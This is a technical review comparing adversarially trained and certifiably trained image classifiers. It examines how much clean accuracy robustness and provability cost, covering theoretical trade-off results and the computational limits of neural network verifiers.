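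A network's measured robustness also depends on the epoch at which training stops. De Palma and colleagues tested this with N-FGSM, a one-step attack with added noise, on PreActResNet18 at 20/255. They evaluated the network after every epoch on 1,000 held-out images. Adversarial accuracy averaged 10.34% for the final network and 12.80% for the best checkpoint. One-step training can collapse suddenly, so the difference is probably larger than it would be for PGD.

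Researchers also choose baselines for different purposes. The distillation paper uses the 30-epoch EDAC teacher because its student had the highest certified accuracy, 35.84%, compared with 35.21% to 35.61% for students of the other three teachers. That is a sensible way to choose a teacher, but it doesn't show that the teacher is the most accurate robust network available.

### Matching robustness instead of radius

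Two networks trained for the same radius can have very different robustness at that radius. Another way to measure the accuracy lost to provability is to compare the certified network's clean accuracy with that of an adversarially trained network that resists attacks equally well.

At 8/255, CTBench's own PGD and MTL-IBP networks match in adversarial accuracy, but their clean accuracies are 24.43 points apart. The adversarial accuracies were measured with different attacks, but the match holds under AutoAttack alone. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, three new MTL-IBP networks averaged 35.42% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

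However, the match depends on a weak PGD network. The five-step PGD network in the table has slightly higher adversarial accuracy than MTL-IBP (37.32% against 36.02%) and 25.53 points more clean accuracy. Trading the extra robustness for clean accuracy could probably widen that gap a little, so at equal adversarial accuracy the certified network loses at least 25 points of clean accuracy.

Doubling the adversarial training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduces clean accuracy less than switching to MTL-IBP at 8/255. The ten-step PGD network that De Palma and colleagues trained at 16/255 has a clean accuracy of 58.44%, 4 points above the MTL-IBP network.

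At 2/255, MTL-IBP is the most robust of CTBench's certified networks, but it has lower accuracy than the PGD network both on clean images and under attack. Training the PGD network to be only as robust as MTL-IBP would probably raise its clean accuracy, so the 9.85-point loss attributed to certifiability probably underestimates the loss at equal robustness. De Palma and colleagues trained a CNN7 that was more robust than the PGD network at this radius, using a one-step method that averaged 74.46% accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

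Comparing networks with similar adversarial accuracy can also understate the clean accuracy lost to provability if the certified network has few proofs. In the TinyImageNet runs in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, CC-DIST, another method that trains a certified network with a robust teacher, reached 32.66% adversarial accuracy, almost level with PGD's 33.16%. Its clean accuracy was only 2.99 points below PGD's, while MTL-IBP's was 10.81 points below. But the verifier proved only 23.57% of the test pictures robust for CC-DIST, compared with 27.73% for MTL-IBP, so part of CC-DIST's smaller loss came from having fewer proofs.

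### When certified networks resist attacks better

In several experiments, some certifiably trained networks withstood attacks better than PGD-trained ones. If certified training also produces extra robustness, some of the accuracy it loses is due to that robustness, and it is wrong to attribute the whole accuracy gap between the two to provability.

Some of these results come from weak baselines. In CTBench, the certified method SABR reaches 36.11% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 35.93% for PGD. On MNIST at 0.3, the best certified method, TAPS, reaches 94.66%, against 93.83% for PGD. EDAC, a stronger baseline, beats both certified networks, with 42.48% on CIFAR-10 and 95.02% on MNIST. A 2023 comparison by De Bartolomeis and colleagues also used a weak baseline. At 8/255, their IBP network reached 32.5% and their adversarially trained network 30.2%. Even one-step N-FGSM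 training reached 37.76% on CNN7 in experiments by De Palma and colleagues.

SortNet, a specialized architecture whose output can't change faster than its input, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255. That makes it provably more robust than CTBench's PGD network, which has an accuracy of 35.93% under attack. SortNet's certified accuracy is also slightly above the 160-epoch PGD network's 40.14% under attack, but below EDAC's 42.48%.

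De Palma and colleagues ran the most direct test on an ordinary network. They trained CNN7 separately with pure IBP and with ten-step PGD, using the same 160-epoch schedule. The IBP training used no attacks. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, clean | IBP, AutoAttack | IBP, proved by intervals | PGD, clean | PGD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 39.37 | 29.43 | 29.02 | 77.07 | 40.14 |
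| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 31.65 | 21.72 | 21.62 | 58.44 | 21.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 23.51 | 16.73 | 16.56 | 39.99 | 15.14 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.67 | 23.56 | 6.15 |

At 8/255, IBP is far behind the PGD network on every measure except proofs. At 16/255, it is slightly ahead under attack, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so this is best treated as a tie. At 24/255, it leads by 1.59 points and the intervals don't overlap. The IBP network is proved robust on 16.56% of pictures, which is more than the share on which the PGD network survives AutoAttack, so the lead at 24/255 can't be explained by attacks failing on the IBP network.

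The IBP network achieves this even though it classifies few pictures correctly, because most of those stay correctly classified under attack. At 24/255, the attack leaves 71% of its correct labels unchanged, compared with 38% for the PGD network.

IBP's lead at 24/255 shrinks from 1.59 points to 0.70 against a better PGD run, in which ten-step PGD on CNN7 averaged 16.03% with the 30-epoch schedule. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, PGD does clearly better than IBP at the same radius. IBP's advantage therefore seems limited to large perturbations on fairly easy data.

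At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, some of the 16.48-point gap in clean accuracy between the PGD and IBP networks must still be due to IBP's greater robustness. We can make a crude estimate of that share from the five-step PGD network at the same radius, which has 49.31% clean and 11.47% adversarial accuracy. Going from five to ten attack steps lowers clean accuracy by 9.32 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 3.67, a loss of about 2.5 points for each point gained. At that rate, PGD would have to lose another 4 points of clean accuracy to match IBP's adversarial accuracy, leaving about 12 of the 16 points due to provability. The loss per point gained probably grows as robustness rises, in which case provability would account for less.

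The two aims also overlap because stronger adversarial training tightens interval bounds, even though its loss does not include them. At 24/255, the interval loss is about 213,000 with five-step PGD and 26,000 with ten-step PGD. IBP training reduces it to 2.2, so adversarial training still leaves the network far from provable.

None of this helps explain the gap at the radii in CTBench. At 8/255 and 2/255, a good adversarially trained CNN7 has higher clean and adversarial accuracy than any of the benchmark's certified networks, so the certified networks' lower clean accuracy doesn't come with more resistance to attack.

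Certified training can be tuned to resist attacks instead of to produce proofs. De Palma and colleagues did this at a perturbation radius of 8/255 with Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the attack loss and the interval loss. The resulting network had 76.30% clean and 38.44% adversarial accuracy, close to the results of ordinary PGD training, but interval arithmetic proved none of its test images robust.

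### Larger networks and generated data

The most robust networks without proofs use architectures other than CNN7. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a network with 74% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from 71% for the best earlier result on the RobustBench leaderboard. This network labels more pictures correctly under attack than the MTL-IBP network does without an attack.

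The two networks differ in much more than provability, so the gap between their accuracies can't be attributed to certification alone. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million pictures made by generative models. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also used a different family of architectures (WideResNets), a smoother activation function than ReLU, and a loss called TRADES that balances accuracy on unaltered pictures against accuracy under attack.

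To find out how much each ingredient contributes, they trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. (CNN7 has more than 10 million parameters.) They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated images, which the researchers measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images.

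The best use of extra computation depended on data quality. With the worst generator, most of it should go into a larger network, while with a good one, the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate. By following such rules, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robustness with 20% less training computation, and beat it by about a point with a network a third of the size. Their formula predicts that adversarial accuracy will rise more slowly with scale and level off near 90%.

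The effect of scale on the comparison is clearest in adversarial accuracy. The best WideResNet is 38 points ahead of MTL-IBP, 74% against 36.02%. But an adversarially trained CNN7 reaches only 42.48%, with EDAC. About 31.5 of the 38 points therefore separate two networks that both lack proofs, and only 6.5 separate adversarial from certified training on the same architecture. Clean accuracy splits in the same way:

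A_adv(large) − A_cert(CNN7) = [A_adv(large) − A_adv(CNN7)] + [A_adv(CNN7) − A_cert(CNN7)]

The first bracket measures how much adversarial training gains from more parameters, more data and better training recipes. It contains no certified network, but an unmatched comparison adds the whole gain to the accuracy loss attributed to certifiability. If the large network's clean accuracy is subtracted from that of a standard CNN7, the loss attributed to robustness will be too small, and could even be negative.

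A matched comparison at large scale would need a certified network of similar size, trained on the same generated images. Extra depth may help certified training less than it helps adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues trained three architectures at 24/255 with a 30-epoch schedule. From a five-layer network to the much deeper PreActResNet18, adversarial accuracy rose from 15.28% to 15.83% with ten-step PGD but fell from 15.26% to 13.67% with Exp-IBP. The runs vary by up to 1.3 points, so neither change is certain. If the pattern holds, anyone who insists on proofs also has to give up the architectures that suit adversarial training best, and for them part of the first bracket is a loss due to certification.

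## Must every robust classifier lose some clean accuracy?

The roughly 12 points of accuracy lost to robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are the difference between two particular networks. Perhaps no classifier that robust can be more accurate, or perhaps adversarial training fails to find the best one. To separate these explanations, let A*(ρ) be the highest clean accuracy any classifier could have with robust accuracy of at least ρ, even if its designer knew the exact distribution of pictures and labels. The unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is then A*(0) − A*(ρ). Nobody can compute this loss for photographs, but we can derive it for some artificial distributions with a short argument.

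### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which robustness unavoidably lowers clean accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x1, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, which are independent normal variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

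Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A classifier that copies the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and doing better requires the weak features. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03y, three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

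An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. But the attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the sign of their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of an unaltered input from the other class.

A cleverer combination of features doesn't help. Let A be the probability that a classifier contradicts the strong and weak features when they point to the same label, and B the probability that it follows the strong feature when they conflict. Without an attack, the weak features point to the correct label, and the strong feature agrees with them 95% of the time, so

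clean error = 0.95A + 0.05B

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. If the strong feature is right, the classifier succeeds only by following it. If the strong feature is wrong too, the classifier succeeds only by contradicting all its evidence. So

robust accuracy ≤ 0.95B + 0.05A

A clean accuracy of 99% requires B to be at most 0.2, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. In general, a clean error of δ limits robust accuracy to δp/(1 − p), or 19δ here. The highest possible robust accuracy is 95%, and a classifier reaches it only by always following the strong feature. Its clean accuracy is then also 95%, so the unavoidable loss in clean accuracy is about 5 points, and more training data can't reduce it.

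The result depends on the radius. At ε = 0.01, the attacked average is still centered two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature's.

At ε = 0.06 the attack also changes which answer is reasonable. When a typical attacked input has a strong feature that still points to the original label, the other label is more than a million times as likely among unaltered inputs with the same feature values. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, under its definition, this attacker doesn't produce adversarial examples. The construction proves that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable, but it applies to photographs only if small changes can make a picture typical of another class.

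### Natural error and boundary error

An attack succeeds on a picture in two cases: the classifier already mislabels it, or the classifier labels it correctly but gives some other picture within the radius a different label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network with 92.20% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, so its natural error is 7.80% and its boundary error is 92.20%. Their adversarially trained network had 79.57% clean accuracy and 41.93% accuracy under the same attack, so its natural error is 20.43% and its boundary error is 37.64%. Adversarial training raised natural error by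 about 13 points and lowered boundary error by about 55 points.

The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't imply that natural error has to rise. Zhang and colleagues give an example where it does. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in strips of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible.

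Zhang and colleagues built the TRADES training method on this split, with one loss term for each kind of error. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. One TRADES network reached 85.55% clean accuracy and 46.63% under attack, against 83.51% and 43.51% for adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore lost at least 2 points of clean accuracy unnecessarily.

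### How far apart image classes lie

Yang and colleagues argue that photographs don't resemble the strips or the weak features. They measured the distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius | Training distance divided by radius |
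|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 54 out of 255 in at least one pixel value, while an attacker at 8/255 can change each value by at most 8. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

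If all classes lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has 100% clean and robust accuracy. An attacker can move a picture at most ε away from its own class, which leaves it more than ε from every other class, so the label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is not intrinsic.

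But that conclusion requires separation between all the pictures that could occur, and the table covers only those in the datasets. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows how misleading a sample can be. If we drew 60,000 inputs from it, with the numbers used above, any two would differ in 10,000 random features, almost certainly by more than 4 in at least one. The closest pair with opposite labels would therefore be more than 60 times the attack radius apart, compared with about 7 times on CIFAR-10. A nearest-class rule could classify the whole sample perfectly and robustly, but no classifier can do so on new inputs.

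Separation in a finite sample therefore proves only that some function classifies those pictures correctly and robustly. A robust classifier might still have to lose some accuracy on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, though they expect nearly identical pictures of different classes to be rare.

Human vision gives better evidence for that expectation, since people rarely notice a change of 8/255. But in a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people labelled only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the rest no longer fitted their original labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a related problem on MNIST. Its attack stays within the permitted limits but changes which digit a picture shows, while the robust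 classifier keeps the old label. This can reduce the true accuracy of certified defences to that of random guessing.

### A proposed limit from Bayes error

If identical inputs can have different labels, even the best classifier makes mistakes, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that photographs always have some label uncertainty because cameras and compression lose information. They use this uncertainty to derive an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The best certified network they cite reached 62.84%.

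They first estimate how densely each class's pictures fill the space of possible pictures, by placing a smooth bump on every known picture and adding up the bumps. Then they spread each class over the permitted changes to its pictures, assuming that a robust classifier must give a picture's whole neighbourhood the same label as the picture. Finally, they count every input where the spread-out classes overlap as lost, and add the remaining label uncertainty elsewhere. The total for CIFAR-10 is about 32.5%.

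Despite the title, the limit isn't specific to certification. It is defined using the lowest robust error over all measurable functions, with no reference to a verifier or a neural network. If the limit is correct, it applies equally to adversarially trained networks.

Those networks appear to exceed the limit. The PGD-trained CNN7 keeps 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 82.62% under attack for a larger network. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues keeps 74% at 8/255, and a classifier that resists every change up to 8/255 also resists every change up to 2/255. Adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so these results don't strictly refute the limit. But if the limit holds, attacks on the 82.62% network must have missed errors on at least 15% of the test pictures.

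The formula itself can also give a limit that is too low. Suppose inputs take only two values, 0 for one class and 2.5 for the other, and the radius is 1. A boundary at 1.25 classifies both robustly. The formula spreads the classes over the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5, then measures robustness on these spread-out inputs. It counts a quarter of them as lost, so it gives a limit of 75% even though 100% is possible.

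The density estimate is also weak, because 5,000 training pictures per class give little information about density in 3,072 dimensions. Even a correct limit on robust accuracy wouldn't determine how much clean accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust.

### Too few training pictures

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, adversarial training has to find it from limited data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that correct extra information can make a learner less accurate. They study noiseless linear regression, where the true weights are both accurate and robust. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its training data exactly.

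Suppose there are three weights, and the true values of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight. The learner leaves the first two at 0, so only the first is wrong, by 1. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The learner picks the smallest such pair, 0.5 and 0.5, so both are wrong by 0.5. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. One more independent input would determine all three weights and reduce the error to zero.

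The added input represents the altered pictures in adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found a matching pattern on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled pictures. They also tested robust self-training, in which a standard network labels 500,000 extra pictures and a second network trains adversarially on the original and extra pictures. The table gives percentage accuracies for a WideResNet at 8/255.

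| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Standard, with extra pictures | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, with extra pictures | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra pictures reduce the clean accuracy lost to robustness from 7.9 to 4.6 points, even though the robust network also resists attacks on 12.7% more of the test pictures. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, robust training doesn't reduce clean accuracy, even without extra data. It raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

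Tsipras and colleagues report a seemingly opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training set. Both trends may belong to one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first grows with more data and then disappears. For an attacker strong enough to change the true label, the gap persists even with unlimited data. CIFAR-10 experiments cover only part of such a curve, so they can't show whether the gap eventually closes.

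The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 appears almost entirely on new pictures. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network labelled 99.84% of its training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of the test pictures, compared with 100% and 93.81% for their standard network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy to 85.20%. Its accuracy under attack barely changed, from 43.51% to 43.07%.

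Theory also supports the view that robust prediction needs more data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a classification task from examples in their input. Standard prediction needs one example to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d to come within the same margin, where d is the number of features. But the paper also proves a trade-off with clean accuracy in this setting, so a shortage of examples isn't the only source of loss there.

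### What remains with unlimited data

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers two classes and allows classifiers of any shape. It compares the boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest error on unaltered inputs. Under mild conditions on the data, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε apart if it is smooth.

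The loss of clean accuracy can be much smaller than that distance suggests. Near the Bayes boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so changing the predicted label there adds little error. If the boundary is smooth and moves a distance proportional to ε, the loss within any bounded region is at most proportional to ε². This agrees with Nakkiran's earlier proposal, discussed by Morris and colleagues, that robust classifiers lose accuracy when the available classifiers are too simple. It also fits the example with weak features, where the conflict fades at a small enough radius.

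The guarantee is of little practical use for photographs. Its finite-data version needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), which is more than 10^6,900 for d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255. The constants are also unknown for image data, so the theorem doesn't show that 8/255 is a small radius.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict in the worst case. Suppose the more likely label changes over a short stretch of inputs and then changes back. A classifier can ignore the stretch, which improves robustness but mislabels the inputs inside it, or follow the stretch, which improves clean accuracy but leaves inputs near its edges open to attack. For the least favourable distributions that satisfy the paper's smoothness conditions, part of the robust error remains even when the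 classifier's designer knows the whole distribution. Over a range of attack radii, no method can achieve the best worst-case rate for both clean and robust error. In one of the paper's examples with n training inputs, requiring the best clean rate multiplies the excess robust error by about n to the power 1/24, which is roughly 1.6 for 50,000 inputs if constants are ignored. The theorem doesn't establish whether photographs contain many such stretches, which is an empirical question.

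### When the measured cost is too high

With ρ as the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network, the measured robustness cost splits as follows:

A_std − A_adv = [A*(0) − A*(ρ)] + [A*(ρ) − A_adv] − [A*(0) − A_std]

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy. The second is how far the adversarially trained network falls short of the best classifier with the same robustness, and the third is how far the standard network falls short of the most accurate classifier. The measured loss exceeds the unavoidable loss whenever the second bracket is larger than the third. This can happen when data is scarce, because robust training seems to need more images than standard training.

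Another cause is the training objective, which doesn't reward clean accuracy on inputs that an attack can defeat anyway. Suppose 90% of inputs have the value 1.5 and one label, 10% have the value 0 and the other label, and the radius is 1. The two neighbourhoods overlap, so no classifier can be robust on both groups, and the highest possible robust accuracy is 90%. A classifier that gives every input the majority label achieves this with 90% clean accuracy, while one that switches labels at 0.4 achieves it with 100%. Robustness doesn't require losing any clean accuracy here, but an objective that counts only worst-case errors scores both classifiers equally. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives another distribution for which several substantially different classifiers all have the lowest possible robust error.

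In practice, adding unaltered pictures to the objective raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, half unaltered and half attacked at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but accuracy under attack fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

Published networks give an upper bound on the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy at moderate robustness. The PGD-trained CNN7 has a measured loss of 12.56 points at 8/255 and keeps 35.93% accuracy under attack. The self-trained WideResNet has 91.8% clean accuracy and keeps 58.5% under a somewhat weaker attack. A*(ρ) covers every possible classifier, whatever its architecture or training data, so it is at least 91.8% at the CNN7's level of robustness, unless stronger attacks would erase the WideResNet's lead of more than 22 points. Since no classifier exceeds 100%, the unavoidable loss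 there is then at most 8.2 points, and at least 4.4 of the CNN7's 12.56 points come from the choice of network, data and training method.

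## Could a stronger verifier prove adversarially trained networks robust?

If a stronger verifier could prove adversarially trained networks robust, the accuracy that certified models lose to provability would be due to the limits of today's verifiers, and the loss would shrink as verifiers improved. This is possible in principle, because a complete verifier can determine whether a network is robust on any image if it runs long enough.

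The verifier wouldn't have to succeed on every picture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench's PGD network withstands AutoAttack on 72.41% of test pictures, while its MTL-IBP network is proved robust on 64.41%. If a verifier could prove the PGD network robust on 89% of the pictures where it withstands the attack, that network would match MTL-IBP's certified accuracy, with clean accuracy 9.85 points higher. The required share is 84% for the PGD network on TinyImageNet and 83% for the EDAC network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

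The argument could fail in two ways. The network may have weaknesses that attacks miss, in which case no verifier can prove it robust. Or it may be robust, but the proofs may take too long to find.

### Proofs for adversarially trained CNN7 networks

Mao and colleagues tried their verifier on just ten pictures, for up to 1,000 seconds each, so their result is weak evidence. Even if the verifier could prove robustness on a quarter of all test pictures, it would fail on all ten pictures in a random sample about 6% of the time.

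De Palma ran a much larger test on four adversarially trained CNN7 networks, using the first 500 test pictures of each dataset. The verifier first computed interval bounds and CROWN's tighter linear bounds, and ran PGD to search for a counterexample. If these didn't settle a picture, it ran branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds per picture. In the table, "refuted" pictures are ones the network mislabels with or without an attack, and "undecided" pictures have neither a proof nor a successful attack. ImageNet64 is ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

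| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 | 72.1 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 | 25.3 | 74.7 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved six of 500 pictures robust and left nearly three quarters of the test set undecided. On both CIFAR-10 networks, almost every picture that survived AutoAttack was undecided.

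The undecided shares are approximate because the attack results cover the full test sets, while the proofs cover only the first 500 pictures. On TinyImageNet, those 500 are easier than average. A certified network was provably robust on 32.6% of them but on only 27.88% of the full set. If the adversarially trained network's provable share drops by the same proportion, about 15% of the full set is provable and 19% is undecided. On ImageNet64, the first 500 pictures are harder than average.

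TinyImageNet is the exception, with proofs for about half of the surviving pictures. The small radius can't fully explain this, since the ImageNet64 network has the same radius and no proofs. The L1 penalty on large weights was ten times as strong for the TinyImageNet network, and experiments on small networks show that this penalty can make verification much faster. But the two networks also differ in data, number of classes and training length.

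At ten minutes for each undecided picture, verifying the full CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 would take one graphics card about 50 days. De Palma estimates about 30 hours for a certified network of the same architecture, and also notes that branch and bound is too slow to check each new input in real time. So even a verifier that succeeded within ten minutes per picture could certify a network's accuracy on a test set but couldn't check pictures as they arrive from a camera.

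### How unstable neurons multiply the work

Each unstable neuron the verifier has to split can double the work, so in the worst case a computer 1,000 times faster can split only ten more neurons in the same time.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed how this works in an exact verifier. Mixed-integer programming is a standard method for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and its output is y. The program adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

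y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

The first and third constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal x when a = 1. Only unstable neurons need a switch. The solver first lets every switch take fractional values, which gives a quick but loose bound, and then fixes switches one at a time until the bound is good enough.

The number of switches depends on training as well as network size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks at radius 0.1 that shared the same architecture of two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 4,804 ReLU neurons. The certifiably trained network had an average of 121 neurons per picture that the verifier couldn't show to be stable, and took 3.5 seconds per picture to verify. The adversarially trained network had 546 such neurons and took 136 seconds. The verifier could also rule out in advance about three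 of the nine rival labels for the adversarially trained network, compared with between six and seven for the certifiably trained one.

In theory, 546 unstable neurons allow about 10¹⁶⁴ pieces, but the solver examined none for at least half of the pictures, because the initial bounds settled them. The hardest picture needed 50,360 pieces. A small minority of pictures took most of the time, so worst-case counts are a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify.

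Better encodings can also make verification much faster. Using l and u in the constraints, instead of the single symmetric limit that some earlier verifiers used, cut the average time on the certifiably trained network from 4,598 to 3.5 seconds. This 1,300-fold speedup came from changing the formulas alone, which is a reason to take the argument for stronger verifiers seriously.

### Small networks that exact verifiers can handle

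On small digit classifiers, exact verification nearly removes the need for certified training. The table gives Tjeng and colleagues' results for three MNIST networks at radius 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 99.04 | 95.90 | 92.79 | 3.00 |
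| Convolutional, certifiably trained | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 0 |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 0 |

For the fully connected network, the verifier took about ten hours in total on eight processors to determine whether each picture was robust. PGD had missed weaknesses on only 0.71% of the test pictures, so more than 99% of the pictures that survived the attack were robust. The adversarially trained convolutional network has 0.93 points more clean accuracy than the certifiably trained one, but was proven robust on 2.83 points fewer pictures. Someone who values clean accuracy could reasonably choose it.

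PGD isn't always that reliable. On certifiably trained networks with the same small architecture and larger radii, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed weaknesses on 3.1% of pictures at radius 0.3 and 9.8% at radius 0.4. AutoAttack is a stronger test than a single PGD run, but some of the undecided CNN7 pictures may still have weaknesses that no attack has found.

Both adversarially trained networks used an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of this penalty by training the same kind of small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.1 and adding one change at a time.

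| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved | Average solving time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970 |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00 | 82.17 | 22.0 |
| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99 | 89.13 | 11.7 |
| + rarely switching neurons simplified | 98.94 | 91.58 | 6.4 |
| + ReLU-stability loss | 98.68 | 94.33 | 0.5 |

The first row covers 100 pictures with up to an hour each, and the others cover all 10,000 with up to two minutes each. Without any of the changes, the verifier can prove robustness for only 19% of pictures, even on this tiny network. The L1 penalty alone raises that share to 82% and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.17 points.

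The ReLU-stability loss in the last row targets unstable neurons directly. For each neuron, training computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input by interval arithmetic, and adds the term

−tanh(1 + l·u)

If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, and the term is close to −1 because their product is positive. If the signs differ and the bounds are far from zero, the product is strongly negative and the term approaches +1. Minimizing the sum therefore pushes neurons to stay on or off throughout the box. By weighting this loss more heavily, Xiao and colleagues cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% and made verification 65 times faster, but clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

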